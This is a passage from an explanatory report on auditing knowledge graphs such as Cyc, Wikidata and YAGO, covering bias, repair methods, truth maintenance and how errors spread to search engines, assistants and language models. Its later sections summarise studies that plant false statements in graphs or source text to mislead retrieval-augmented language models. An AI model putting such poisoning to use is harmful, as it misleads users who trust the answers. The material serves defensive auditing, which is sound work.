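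The computer scientist Alison Adam, the best-known critic of this goal, argues in *Artificial Knowing* (1998) that AI systems contain a masculine view of the world. In discussing Cyc, she responds to Lenat's remark that everybody has this consensual knowledge, whether "a professor, a waitress, a six-year old child, or even a lawyer". Adam replies that one could easily argue that such different people have different views of what is common knowledge. She calls Cyc's models of the world "hegemonic" because, in her view, they unconsciously reflect the views of people in privileged positions.

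According to Kraft and Soulier, Adam argues that Cyc could hold only one view of the world at a time because it didn't allow contradictory information. Adam also objects that its developers, described as middle-class, Western, professional men, decided which view that would be. In *Designing Intersections-Designing Subjectivity*, a paper on sex discrimination law, Adam and Furnival add that AI systems can appear "perspectiveless" while ignoring other people's knowledge.

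The first part doesn't fit Cyc's design, because contexts let Cyc hold rival views. Sherron (2000), in *Constructing Common Sense*, shares many of Adam's concerns but defends Cyc on this ground. Each group's common sense could go into its own context, labelled with its authors, so users could trace a conclusion back to the views behind it. Lenat and Marcus likewise call culture an important type of context and expect that making it explicit will reduce misunderstandings.

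Adam's criticism is strongest for generalisations about how people behave and what they value. It would be unfair to apply it to all of Cyc, because a great deal of Cyc consists of assertions that a professor and a waitress would both accept, such as that horses have heads and that nobody can be in two places at once.

For those, it matters whether Cyc's builders filled the contexts. Sherron conceded in 2000 that Cyc did not yet include multiple perspectives. Her example was a system with modern medical knowledge but no traditional practices, an omission that suggests they aren't worth recording. She also suspected that the views of very poor people were missing because they would never buy the product.

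Even with many cultural contexts, somebody has to decide which view goes into the general context that the others inherit. If one culture's habits are the default, a context for another culture will give the first culture's answer to every question its own assertions don't cover. A new context with 50 assertions could look like a separate point of view while taking nearly all its answers from the general context.

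An auditor with access to Cyc could measure this by asking the same few hundred questions about everyday behaviour in each cultural context and counting how many answers rest on assertions written specifically for that context. People from each culture could then judge the inherited answers. Nobody seems to have published such a test, or even a list of the cultures Cyc's contexts cover.

Sherron also points out that Cyc can show the source of every assertion behind an answer, but the inference happens in the background, and users who find an answer natural have no reason to ask for its sources. Users who share a Western professional's assumptions are therefore the least likely to check them.

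### Gaps in Wikidata

Outsiders can audit Wikidata's coverage much more easily, because they can download the whole graph. According to figures that Kraft and Usbeck cite, about 70% of the people in Wikidata are male, 20% are female and less than 1% are neither. For the remaining 10% or so, editors haven't recorded a gender. Kraft and Soulier counted the people in a copy from October 2022 and also found that about 20% were women.

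Missing data makes even the share of women uncertain. It would be about 30% if everyone without a recorded gender were a woman, and 22% if their genders were distributed like the recorded ones. For other attributes, the gaps are so large that percentages mean little. *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased* reports that more than 97% of the people in Wikidata have no recorded religion and more than 83% have no recorded language. Editors may be more likely to record a person's religion if it is unusual for their country or important to their career, in which case the recorded religions would be a poor guide to everyone else's.

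Kraft and Soulier also cite studies that found significant gaps in coverage by race and citizenship. Wikidata's entries about Germans also receive significantly more edits than those about Vietnamese people, so mistakes in the latter probably last longer. Editors use more bots for content about Germany, which adds to the difference. A 2018 survey found that more than half of the editors in Wikimedia's projects, which include Wikidata and Wikipedia, were in Western Europe. In a 2023 survey, 13% of active editors were women.

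Whether 20% is too low depends on the share of women among people who meet Wikidata's criteria for inclusion, rather than in the world's population, which is half female. The two groups differ a lot. The most common occupation in Wikidata is researcher, a job that only about 2% of people in the United States have. Many of the people who meet the criteria also lived when women were shut out of most public careers.

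Suppose that a share w of the people who qualify are women, and that editors have covered a share c_w of the qualifying women and c_m of the qualifying men. The share of women in the graph is then

w × c_w / (w × c_w + (1 − w) × c_m)

An auditor has to measure how well editors cover each sex directly, because the same overall share of women can have different causes. If 22% of the people who qualify are women and editors cover both sexes equally well, women make up 22% of the people in the graph, and the gap comes entirely from who qualifies. If 30% are women but editors cover them only two thirds as often as men, women still make up 22%. One way to measure coverage is to take complete lists from outside the graph, such as all the members of a parliament since 1950, and compare the percentages of women and men on them who have an entry.

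This works for parliaments because election is a clear criterion. In many other fields, people qualify only if others have written about them, so prejudice can affect who is on the list. Kraft and Soulier report that members of marginalised communities face higher standards for notability. An auditor who took the names from old reference works could find equal coverage of women and men because those works left out the same women as the graph.

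The dispute intensifies when the data are complete but one-sided. Kraft and Usbeck use the example of American presidents, who have all been men. A list of them is factual, but software that generalises from it will predict that a woman can't become president. They would prefer to base such inferences on a description of the world as it should be rather than as it is.

Janowicz and colleagues extracted popes, five-star generals and American presidents from DBpedia, added the fact that all of them were male, and ran a program that looks for general rules. It produced, with high confidence, the rules that every pope, every five-star general and every president is male. The rule about popes follows from the definition of the office. The rule about generals describes a rank that no longer exists, so it will never apply to anyone new. Only the rule about presidents is misleading, because a woman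 could win the next election. The program can't distinguish these cases without outside knowledge.

In this example, the fault is in the rule, not the records. A list of male presidents doesn't logically imply "all presidents are male" unless someone has stated that rule or told the software to treat the list as complete for all time. An auditor can therefore reject the rule and leave the list alone, which is an advantage of curated logic over methods that learn patterns from the data.

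Changing the records to produce fairer conclusions would be much more dangerous. Janowicz and colleagues support work on debiasing, but they warn that it depends on social norms, which differ between countries. They also warn that governments could use the same methods for censorship and manipulation. For example, a government that considers a protest movement shameful could remove the movement's members from a graph and claim that the result is balanced.

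## Repairing the graph and withdrawing what followed

After finding a false or slanted conclusion, an auditor has to choose which stated assertions to delete, then withdraw the conclusions that depended on them and check that the repair did more good than harm. Software can handle the withdrawal by itself, but a person usually has to choose what to delete, because logic shows which statements together lead to a conclusion but not which of them is false.

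### Finding every justification

Suppose that the small graph of twelve statements has picked up three mistakes. An editor confused Carla with a nurse of the same name and entered "Carla is a nurse". A bot came across her doctorate in law and added "Carla is a doctor". Somebody else accidentally made "lawyer" a subclass of "medical professional". The software now concludes that Carla has medical training, and this conclusion has three justifications (leaving out the rules, which are sound):

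| False statement | True statements it combines with |
|---|---|
| Carla is a nurse | Every nurse is a medical professional. Medical professionals have medical training. |
| Carla is a doctor | Every doctor is a medical professional. Medical professionals have medical training. |
| Every lawyer is a medical professional | Carla is a lawyer. Medical professionals have medical training. |

If the auditor deletes only "Carla is a nurse", the conclusion stays, because the other two justifications still support it. A successful repair has to remove at least one statement from every justification, and a set of statements that does this is a hitting set. In 1987 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published a method that finds justifications and hitting sets in the same search:

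1. Find one justification.
2. For each statement in it, make a copy of the graph without that statement.
3. In each copy, look for another justification. If there is one, repeat step 2.
4. When a copy no longer implies the conclusion, the statements missing from it form a hitting set. Discard any hitting set that contains a smaller one.

Here the search ends with nine possible repairs. One deletes a single statement and the other eight delete three each.

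Exhaustive searches of this kind don't scale to large graphs, according to *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Nentidis, Akasiadis and colleagues, 2025). One workaround is to divide the graph into modules, one for each individual, and search them separately. But a graph may hold half of a contradiction under "Bob" and the other half under "Bobby", and state elsewhere that they are the same person. The search misses this contradiction because neither module contains all of it.

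### When the smallest repair deletes a true statement

Deleting the true statement "medical professionals have medical training" would be the smallest repair, since all three justifications use it, but it would leave all three mistakes in place. The graph would still classify Carla as a medical professional and would no longer imply that Ana and Ben have medical training.

Preferring the smallest repair makes sense when errors are independent and equally likely. If every statement has a 1% chance of being wrong, one particular error is nearly 10,000 times as likely as three particular errors together. The preference fails here because a general statement that many people have read is much less likely to be wrong than a bot's guess about Carla.

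Theorists of belief revision, the study of how to change a set of beliefs, recommend losing as little information as possible. Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, knew of no working system that used this advice to choose what to delete. The advice would give the right answer in the small graph, where deleting the three false statements removes six assertions, including derived ones, and deleting the true one removes seven.

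Now suppose that the graph lists 2,000 lawyers. Deleting the wrong class link would remove over 4,000 assertions, because the software has inferred from it that every lawyer is a medical professional and has medical training. The repair with the fewest deletions is now to keep the link and delete "Carla is a lawyer", "Carla is a nurse" and "Carla is a doctor". This removes only seven assertions, but the graph still wrongly records the other 1,999 lawyers as having medical training. This rule is therefore most likely to keep the errors that have produced the most conclusions.

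Nentidis and colleagues describe another common policy: keep all general statements and delete only statements about individuals. It works on their example, a graph in which Bob, a person, belongs to Robby, a robot. This leads to two contradictions, and an auditor could resolve both by deleting either the statement about Bob or the general statement that people and equipment are disjoint. The policy keeps the general statement, which is correct. For Carla, however, it allows only one minimal repair, the same one that deletes "Carla is a lawyer" and keeps the false link. The policy would also fail for "gene" in Wikidata if the mistake there really was a class link.

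Users can also rank statements by importance, so that the software deletes the least important ones first. Shapiro describes a system called SNePSwD that accepts such a ranking. If Carla's auditor ranked recent imports and unreviewed edits lowest, the software would delete exactly the three mistakes. But the ranking needs auditing too, since an editor who ranks a stereotype highly makes it harder to remove.

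An auditor could quickly block the conclusion by recording an exception, "Carla has no medical training", because the premise about medical professionals is only default-true. But Carla would still be a nurse, a doctor and a medical professional in the graph, so the exception would hide a sign of the mistakes without correcting them.

The number of possible repairs also grows quickly with the number of contradictions. Ten unrelated contradictions with four statements each have over a million minimal repairs (4¹⁰). David (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Repair*, points out that SHACL, a standard language for writing constraints on graphs, provides no way to explain why a violation occurs or how to repair it. Software would be more useful if it showed a person each justification, with the source and reach of every statement in it.

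The same is true of slanted assertions. "Carla is dishonest" follows from "Carla is a lawyer" and "lawyers are dishonest". Deleting either premise would remove the conclusion, but only someone who recognises the prejudice will know which to delete.

### One retraction, three methods

Once the auditor has chosen, the software has to withdraw the conclusions that no longer have support. Suppose that Eva is a doctor with her own practice, and that somebody has wrongly entered "Eva is a nurse at the hospital". The graph records correctly that she is a doctor, and the software has drawn three conclusions:

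| Conclusion | What it follows from in one step |
|---|---|
| Eva has medical training | Eva is a nurse at the hospital, *or* Eva is a doctor |
| Eva works for the hospital | Eva is a nurse at the hospital, *or* the hospital employs Eva |
| The hospital employs Eva | Eva works for the hospital |

If the editor deletes the false statement, "Eva has medical training" should stay because she is a doctor, but the other two statements should be removed because they now support only each other.

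A simple approach is to count the ways of deriving each conclusion and withdraw it when the count reaches zero, but this can fail when conclusions support each other in a loop. The deletion lowers the count for "Eva works for the hospital" only from two to one, because the other conclusion about her job still supports it, so both survive. Motik (2015), in *Incremental Materialisation and its Relationship to Stream Reasoning*, notes that basic counting works only if the rules can't form such loops.

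**Doyle's truth maintenance.** In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle published a system that keeps one current set of beliefs, marks each statement "in" or "out", and stores the steps behind each conclusion. When an editor retracts a statement, the system follows those steps forward, marks the consequences out, and then reinstates any it can rebuild from what is left. In Shapiro's summary, a conclusion stays in if it has another justification. Taken literally, that rule would fail on Eva's job just as counting does, but Doyle's system also requires support that doesn't lead back to the conclusion itself. After the retraction, Eva's medical training is therefore still in, but her hospital job is out.

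Johan de Kleer's 1986 system labels each conclusion with every minimal set of assumptions that supports it. "Eva has medical training" has two such sets, {nurse at the hospital} and {doctor}. Each conclusion about her job has only {nurse at the hospital}, because the loop adds no new assumption. After the retraction, a conclusion still holds if at least one of its sets contains no retracted assumption, so the software reaches the right answer without retracing any steps.

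These labels contain the same information as the justifications an auditor needs to choose a repair. The auditor can compare repairs by switching assumptions off and on. The thesis *Truth maintenance in knowledge-based systems* extends de Kleer's method to find the axioms behind errors in ontologies, and tests it on SUMO. However, labels can become huge. If a conclusion needs ten premises and each can follow from either of two assumptions of its own, its label has 1,024 sets. The labels also leave out the intermediate steps, so they are less helpful than Doyle's records for explaining a conclusion.

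**Delete-and-rederive.** Many programs store the closure to answer queries quickly but don't store how they derived it. *A Differential Datalog Interpreter* (2023) describes delete-and-rederive as the most used method for updating such a closure. In the first pass, the software deletes everything that could depend on the retracted statement, here all three conclusions. In the second, it looks for other ways to derive what it deleted. It restores "Eva has medical training" because she is a doctor. It can't restore either conclusion about her job, because each depends on the other and both were deleted.

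This method can waste a lot of work. Suppose a conclusion has two independent supports and starts a chain of 1,000 more conclusions. If an editor deletes one of the supports, nothing should change, but the software deletes all 1,001 conclusions and then derives them again. *Incremental Update of Datalog Materialisation* (Motik, Nenov and colleagues, 2015) tests a method that reduces this waste. The new method was several orders of magnitude more efficient than delete-and-rederive on some inputs and never much less efficient. *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2017) combines delete-and-rederive with counting. With this combination, the software doesn't delete a conclusion in the first pass if it still has support from outside any loop, so Eva's medical training would never disappear.

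### What a retraction can add or miss

Deleting a statement can also create conclusions. If an editor removes "Carla works without pay" from the small graph, the software should conclude that she gets paid, because nothing blocks the default any more. Doyle's system handles this by recording which conclusions depend on the absence of a statement. Likewise, deleting a prejudiced exception such as "men hide their feelings" should restore the conclusions it had blocked.

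None of these methods can withdraw a conclusion if its origin is missing from the records. For example, if an assertion in ConceptNet prompted AnalogySpace to guess another, and volunteers then approved the guess as a stated assertion, deleting the original assertion would leave the approved one in place.

### Checking the result

Recounting the contradictions or constraint violations is an unreliable way to check a repair. The number of conflicts rose after Patel-Schneider and Doğan's chemistry repair in Wikidata, for example, and the count can also fall without anybody correcting an error.

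In *Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations*, Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) compared violations of 13 kinds of constraint in copies of Wikidata from 2019 and 2023. Of about 21 million violations in 2019, some 14 million had disappeared by 2023, but the total had grown to about 193 million, largely because editors had added new constraints and a lot of data.

Many of the 14 million violations disappeared because editors changed the constraint. Editors had deleted the constraint itself in 74% of cases where it forbade certain combinations of statements, and in 73% of cases where it allowed only one value. One Wikidata constraint requires everyone listed as a cast member to have an occupation from a specified list. When editors added 14 occupations to this list and removed two, the change cleared 396,000 violations and led to 863,000 new ones.

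Even when editors did change the data, they may have deleted true statements. Some relations, such as "sibling", should hold in both directions. If the graph says that Ana is Ben's sibling but not that Ben is Ana's, an editor can clear the violation either by adding the missing statement or by deleting the existing one. Of the violations of this kind that disappeared, editors had cleared 95% by deleting the existing statement and 4% by adding the missing one. Ferranti and colleagues didn't check how many of the deleted statements were true.

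A fair recount applies the same constraints to the graph before and after the repair. The auditor should also rerun any test questions, as SUMO's developers do.

The auditor can estimate how many true conclusions a repair removed by comparing the closures before and after it and asking people to judge a random sample of the removed conclusions. Suppose that a repair removes 12,000 conclusions and that 30 of a sample of 200 are true. The estimate is then that 15% of the removed conclusions, or 1,800, were true, with a Wilson interval of about 1,300 to 2,500. The auditor can then look at what those 30 have in common and restore the missing support, often by replacing a wrong class link with the correct one.

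### Learning repairs from past edits

Replacing a wrong statement often preserves more information than deleting it. If the graph records that Colin Powell served under Bush, a place in Illinois, the best repair is to replace the place with George W. Bush. Wikidata has many examples of how editors make repairs. Shenoy and colleagues collected 76.5 million statements that its editors had removed and another 10 million that they had deprecated.

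In *Learning How to Correct a Knowledge Base from the Edit History*, Pellissier Tanon, Bourgaux and Suchanek used past edits to train a program that suggests corrections. The program looks for rules that connect a type of violation with the edit that resolved it, then applies them to similar violations. On Wikidata, it did significantly better than simpler methods. A 2021 successor, *Neural Knowledge Base Repairs*, replaces the rules with a neural network that also uses the text of labels and web pages. This network also outperformed the methods it was compared with.

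Past edits are a good guide to what editors will accept, but not necessarily to what is true. If editors usually clear a certain warning by deleting a true statement, the program will learn to suggest that deletion. It can also learn to enforce a slanted constraint. Pellissier Tanon and colleagues give the example of a constraint that allows only "male", "female" and "nonbinary" as genders. If editors have been replacing other values with one of these three, the program may propose the same change for everyone else, whether or not it fits them. People should therefore check a sample of its suggestions against outside sources before a bot applies them.

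### What filtering removed from YAGO

*YAGO 4* (Pellissier-Tanon, Weikum and Suchanek, 2020) takes a much blunter approach. It builds a separate graph from Wikidata's statements and leaves out whatever violates its constraints. The paper gives an example of the problem it wanted to avoid in Wikidata, where a chain of links ran from "tourist attraction" to "mathematical concept", so a query for mathematical concepts returned the Potala Palace in Lhasa alongside tensors and polynomials.

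"YAGO 4: A Reason-able Knowledge Base" replaced the upper part of Wikidata's hierarchy with classes from Schema.org, a vocabulary for describing web pages, and added constraints for each relation. The constraints removed 132 million (28%) of the 474 million statements whose relations it had kept from Wikidata. Of the removed statements, 89 million used a relation that wasn't allowed for the kind of thing they described, 42 million had the wrong kind of value or a badly formatted one, and 0.6 million gave a relation too many values.

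When statements conflicted, the software removed them all rather than choosing between them. It dropped both birthplaces if a person had two on record, and both class links if something was assigned to two disjoint classes. In terms of hitting sets, this keeps only the statements that *every* minimal repair would keep. The approach avoids an arbitrary choice but often removes a true statement along with the false one.

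Suchanek, Alam and colleagues (2023), in *YAGO 4.5*, restored many of the detailed classes that YAGO 4 had left out:

| | YAGO 4 | YAGO 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of statements the constraints removed | 28% | About 6% |
| Classes | 10,000 | 133,000 |
| Classes in Wikidata at the time | 2.4 million | 2.8 million |
| Program that confirmed consistency | HermiT (only on entities with an English Wikipedia article) | Pellet |

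The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the newer version also leaves out material for other reasons. For example, Suchanek and colleagues excluded 39 million scholarly articles, almost half the entities they would otherwise have had.

While building the hierarchy for YAGO 4.5, the software removed 57 loops and rejected about 9,000 class links that would have put a class under two disjoint top-level classes. It rejected a link if it conflicted with links already in place, so the outcome may depend on the order in which the software added the links. If it added a wrong link before a correct one that conflicted with it, it would have kept the wrong link and rejected the correct one.

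Neither the 28% nor the 6% is an error rate, because the constraints also remove true statements and keep false or slanted statements that fit them. They remove a true statement, for instance, when YAGO's makers didn't provide for its relation or when Wikidata lacks the class link that would have made it acceptable.

Auditors can now estimate what share of the statements removed by the filter are true. Télécom Paris' *YAGO 4.6*, the latest version, has 167 million statements and comes with logs of what the software excluded. If people judged a random sample of 400 excluded statements, they could estimate that share to within about five percentage points. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate yet.

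## Errors that leave the graph for search engines, assistants and language models

Editors can retract a false statement and everything the software inferred from it, but only inside the graph. Search engines and voice assistants often work from their own copies, which may keep the error. Language models make correction harder still, because they mix what they retrieve from a graph with what they learned in training.

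### False entries in search panels and voice assistants

In May 2018, Google's information panel for the California Republican Party listed "Nazism" as one of its ideologies. According to CBS News' *Wikipedia Blamed For Google Linking California GOP To Nazism*, an anonymous user had added the word to the party's Wikipedia article on 24 May. Vice's *Google Started a Political Shitstorm Because of Its Over-Reliance on Wikipedia* reports that the word stayed there until the following Wednesday, but Google still showed it the next day.

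Quartz suggests that Google was slow to pick up a correction because it had stored a copy of the article, which it could have displayed for up to a week. Poynter (2018) instead blames a second edit, which Wikipedia's editors removed within a minute, so Google would have had to copy the article during that minute.

The best-documented delay involves OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit much as they edit Wikidata. On 10 August 2018, a vandal gave New York City an antisemitic name. The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018) says OpenStreetMap quickly reverted the edit, but it had already entered the review queue at Mapbox, a company that supplies maps to other services. Mapbox's software flagged the name, but a human reviewer approved it by mistake, and it appeared on Mapbox's public map on 30 August.

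According to Gundersen's *Zero tolerance for hate speech*, the name was live for four hours, and possibly longer on devices that had stored the map. Mapbox reviewed an average of 70,000 changes a day, so occasional human error was likely. Checking whether OpenStreetMap still contained the new name would have caught this error.

Apple's assistant Siri has repeated several false entries. In October 2017, it named the pop song "Despacito" as Bulgaria's national anthem (Segarra, 2017, *Siri Thought ‘Despacito’ Was the National Anthem of Bulgaria*). *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) traces this answer to a vandalised Wikidata entry. In July 2018, Siri said that the comic-book writer Stan Lee had died, though he was alive. Gizmodo traced that mistake to a date of death that a user had added to Wikidata.

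Siri also answered "What is an Indian?" with racist stereotypes. The answer apparently came from a Wikipedia edit of 8 June 2017, and Krishna's *This Is Why Siri Has An Offensive Answer* reports that users had noticed it over a two-month period. But when vandals kept replacing Donald Trump's picture on Wikipedia with an obscene one in 2018, a Wikipedia administrator quoted in iMore's *Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia* said that Siri seemed to follow the changes almost in real time.

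| False entry | Time at the source | Time in the product |
|---|---|---|
| "Nazism" as a party's ideology | About six days | Still there the day after its removal |
| Antisemitic name for New York | Quickly reverted | Four hours, 20 days after the edit |
| Racist answer about Indians | Not reported | About two months or more |
| "Despacito" as Bulgaria's anthem | Not reported | Unknown, but Apple fixed it within about a day of the first report |
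| Stan Lee's death | Not reported | At least until the next morning |
| Obscene picture of Trump | On and off for about two hours | On and off over roughly the same period |

These cases are from 2017 and 2018, and the companies may have improved their checks since. They are also weak evidence of how common such errors are, because journalists write about the absurd and offensive ones. A wrong birth year could stay in a search panel for years without making the news.

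### What copying does to an error

Suppose that a product refreshes its copy of a graph every T days, and that an error stays in the graph for d days, where d is less than T. The chance that a refresh picks up the error is d/T. If it does, the product shows the error for T days, until the next refresh. The average time on display is therefore

(d/T) × T = d

With weekly refreshes, an error that lasts an hour has a 1 in 168 chance of getting into the product, but then it stays for a week. Refreshing more often replaces a few long-lived errors with many brief ones, but doesn't reduce the total time errors are on display, on average.

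A waiting period reduces the number of errors that reach a product. If the product accepts new statements only after they have stood for a day, but applies corrections at once, it blocks any error that editors remove within a day. A one-day wait would have kept out the picture of Trump but not "Nazism", which stood for six days. The drawback is that true new statements also arrive a day late.

The more copies there are, the more likely one of them contains the error. If ten products refresh weekly at independent times, the chance that at least one copies an error that lasted a day is 1 − (6/7)¹⁰, or 79%. The editor who corrects the source may not know these copies exist. A product could solve this by storing the source edit with each statement. It could then withdraw the statement as soon as an editor reverted that edit, much as truth maintenance withdraws a conclusion that has lost its support.

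Copying can also create errors even when nobody has entered anything false. *Wikidata as Semantic Infrastructure* gives the example of Tibet. The English Wikipedia separates the geographic region from the Tibet Autonomous Region, a political entity, but other language editions draw the distinction differently. A bot that merges data from these editions can attach a true statement about the geographic region to the political entity, or the reverse.

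### How well software detects vandalism

Wikidata receives about ten edits per second, so its volunteers rely on software to choose which ones to check. The production system, ORES, dates from 2016 and uses mainly information about the editor and the circumstances of the edit. Trokhymovych and colleagues built a successor that also examines the content of the edit. It turns each change, including changes to triples, into text, and a language model scores that text. A second program combines the score with information about the editor.

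Trokhymovych and colleagues tested the new system and ORES on 645,000 edits that people made in the summer of 2023. To catch 99% of the vandalism, volunteers would have to check 29% of the edits with the new system and 55% with ORES. With the new system, they could catch 90% by checking only 9% of the edits, so most of the work goes into finding the last few cases. When these results were published in 2025, the new system still needed testing with editors before Wikidata could adopt it.

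"Vandalism" in this test means edits that other editors had reverted, after some filtering, so damage that nobody noticed counts as a good edit. For *Debiasing Vandalism Detection Models at Wikidata* (Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues, 2019), a reviewer checked 250 edits that registered users had made in 2016 and that nobody had reverted as vandalism. The reviewer judged 11 of them to be vandalism (4.4%, Wilson interval 2.5% to 7.7%). At that rate, the 548,000 such edits in the test data would include about 24,000 cases of vandalism, about ten times the 2,429 that editors had caught. A detector that finds 99% of the known vandalism could therefore miss much of the vandalism that editors overlooked.

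Like the programs that learn repairs from past edits, these detectors learn what editors accept, so they will tend to miss common prejudices.

Protection also varies by language. Editors revert changes to non-English text more than twice as often as changes to English text, and vandalism in non-English text lasts more than twice as long. The new system outperforms ORES in both groups, but by a larger margin in English.

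### Bias against new and unregistered editors

A vandalism detector called WDVD scored a Wikidata edit correctly stating that the German politician Guido Westerwelle died in Cologne. The vandalism score was 0.0001 when a registered user entered the statement and 0.0908, about 900 times as high, when an anonymous user did.

Heindorf and colleagues found that the vandalism detectors WDVD and ORES gave harmless edits by anonymous users scores that were on average 311 and 133 times as high, respectively, as those for harmless edits by registered users. Some of the supposedly harmless edits were vandalism that editors had missed, and correcting for this with a sample of 1,000 edits lowered the ratio for WDVD to 143. They also built a detector that ignores who made the edit, and its ratio was 12.

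The scores do reflect a real difference. In the training and validation data, 9% of anonymous edits were vandalism, 300 times the 0.03% rate for registered users' edits. Using this information just to rank edits for human review is reasonable, but using it to revert edits automatically is much harder to defend, because an honest newcomer then loses a correct contribution for what other newcomers did.

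Fairness and detection can also conflict. The version of Trokhymovych and colleagues' system that ignored the editor was their fairest, flagging anonymous edits about twice as often as registered ones. They chose the combined version because it detected more vandalism, although it flagged anonymous edits 4.4 times as often. ORES did so 5.7 times as often. (Even a perfect detector would flag them more often, because more of them are vandalism.)

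Human reviewers show a similar bias. In a sample of harmless edits, they had reverted 103 of 126 by anonymous users and 42 of 977 by registered users. These rates aren't typical, because Heindorf and colleagues drew half of the original sample from reverted edits. But this doesn't distort the odds ratio, which implies that the odds of a harmless edit being reverted were about 100 times as high for anonymous users. Part of the difference could arise because beginners' edits look odd even when correct.

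These mistakes can cause more mistakes, because reviewers' decisions become training data for the next detector. Earlier research also found that newcomers are more likely to leave if software reverts their edits, so a graph that already has few editors from some countries can lose the people most able to fill its gaps.

### Planted statements

A vandal who wants attention can edit a famous person's entry, but someone who wants to change many answers unnoticed risks detection with every false statement they add. If only a few of those statements are likely to survive, the ones with the largest reach do the most damage.

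Reach is just as useful to defenders. In the earlier example of a graph with a million statements, 1,000 statements supported 60% of all conclusions. Requiring a second person to approve changes to those 1,000 would protect most conclusions while leaving 99.9% of statements open to ordinary editing. This rule would not protect a particular person or company from a false statement with little reach.

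Some systems search a knowledge graph for statements relevant to a question and pass them to a language model, which writes the answer. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, added a small number of false statements to the graphs behind four of these systems. For more than 90% of the targeted questions, the search returned at least one of the false statements.

The model didn't always accept a false statement from the graph, because it had sometimes learned the correct fact in training. But Zhao and colleagues also found that models with stronger graph reasoning were more sensitive to false statements, presumably because a model that follows the graph's links carefully will also follow the false ones.

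False or misleading text can also distort the graphs that some systems build automatically from documents. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), altered source text reduced the share of correct answers from 95% to 50% in Microsoft's GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% in a similar system, LightRAG. No person had checked these graphs, so the figures don't apply directly to Cyc or Wikidata.

### Answering questions from a noisy or incomplete graph

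Random errors can do much less harm than planted ones. In *DrKGC* (2025), a language model predicted missing links in a graph based on WordNet. When researchers replaced 20% of the training statements with random false ones, the model's scores fell by only about 8%. Random errors rarely support the same wrong answer, but a shared prejudice or a mistake in an import script produces many errors that do.

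*Don't Worry About Quality* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studied more realistic errors by having five language models build graphs from the same texts. Some relations were too general, reversed or attached to the wrong thing, and some links and details such as dates were missing. With LightRAG, the choice of model strongly affected the results. On one set of questions, the search found 17% of the relevant passages when the smallest model had built the graph and 56% when the best one had.

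A missing link can be as harmful as a false one, because the search still returns whatever fits best. If a question takes three steps and the link for the second is missing, the system may continue from an unrelated entity and produce a chain that looks complete. Ma and colleagues try to prevent this with a check after each step. They convert the candidates' scores into shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1, and calculate

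N = 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …)

If five candidates have equal shares, N is 5. If one has 90% and the other four have 2.5% each, N is about 1.2. When N is too high, the system searches the original text instead of building the next step on a guess. Ma and colleagues report that this keeps results stable when they add errors to the graph. But N measures only how clearly one group of candidates stands out, so a false statement that fits the question perfectly would pass.

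In *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such systems can infer an answer that the graph no longer states. They removed statements from three graphs, including one with 20 million statements from Wikidata, but kept the evidence for inferring them. For example, a graph might lack the statement that Jaxon Bieber is Justin Bieber's brother but still record that they have the same father.

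All six systems found the removed answers much less often, even in a graph of simple family relations. The drop was smaller for systems trained on graphs. In one case, the search returned the statement that Ian Holm's spouse was Penelope Wilton, but the model answered "Marriage" when asked for his spouse.

The test is slightly unfair because some of the inferences were weak. A rule could qualify if it held in as few as 30% of the cases it applied to, so a cautious system might reasonably not use it. The six systems also date from 2023 and 2024, and current models are probably better at this kind of inference. Still, a rule engine with the relevant rule would have recovered every removed answer, along with the steps that led to it.

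### When robustness means ignoring the graph

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) altered graphs so heavily that their structure and meaning differed greatly from the originals. Models that used the graphs for tasks such as answering questions and recommending products still performed about as well as before. Raman and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the models were reasoning with the graph at all, rather than as evidence of robustness.

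Suppose that one model ignores the graph and answers 80 of 100 questions correctly from memory, whether or not the graph has errors. Another model always follows the graph, and gets all 100 right when the graph is perfect and 80 when a fifth of the relevant statements are false. The second model does at least as well as the first in both cases, even though the first looks more robust because its score never drops.

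To limit the role of memory, Zhou and colleagues replaced the names in the graph with random numbers, so that Barack Obama became "39", and compared the results with those for ordinary names. Scores were consistently higher with names, which suggests that the models were drawing partly on what they already knew. COMeT had also been trained on text earlier, so its output may partly reflect that training too.

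An auditor should therefore also run the questions without any graph, and with a graph in which selected facts have been changed. If the graph lists Ana's birthplace as Oslo and the auditor changes it to Lima, a model that uses the graph should change its answer. Invented people are best for this test because the model's training data contains nothing about them.

The result affects whether anyone can correct the system's mistakes. If the model answers from memory, the statements displayed next to its answer may not have influenced it, and correcting them won't change the answer the next user gets.

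### Using a graph to check a model's output

A graph can also be used to check what a language model has written. Alber and colleagues tested this for medical misinformation, in a study mainly about poisoned training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that their screen, based on biomedical knowledge graphs, found 91.9% of the harmful output and that 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful, which gives an F1 score of about 86%.

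The second figure, the share of warnings that are right, falls when harmful output is rare, as it does for the automated judges of graph statements. If half the output in the test was harmful but only 5% is in practice, fewer than one in five of the screen's warnings will be right. That may be acceptable if a doctor reviews the warnings, but not if the software blocks the flagged answers without review.

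If the graph lacks a true statement, for instance because a treatment is new, the screen may flag correct advice. If the graph contains a false statement, the screen approves the same falsehood from the model and may flag the correction. For example, if the graph wrongly lists a drug as safe in pregnancy, the screen would approve that claim in every answer from every model that uses it. The screen also approves slanted assertions found in the graph, so a model that repeats a prejudice from the graph appears to have confirmed it.

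The screen is weakest when the model and the graph share a source, such as Wikipedia, because their agreement adds no evidence. An auditor can test for this by planting known errors in a private copy of the graph and counting how many false answers the screen approves. Checking a sample of approved answers against independent sources would also reveal errors the graph and the model already share.

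## How bias spreads in learned models by comparison

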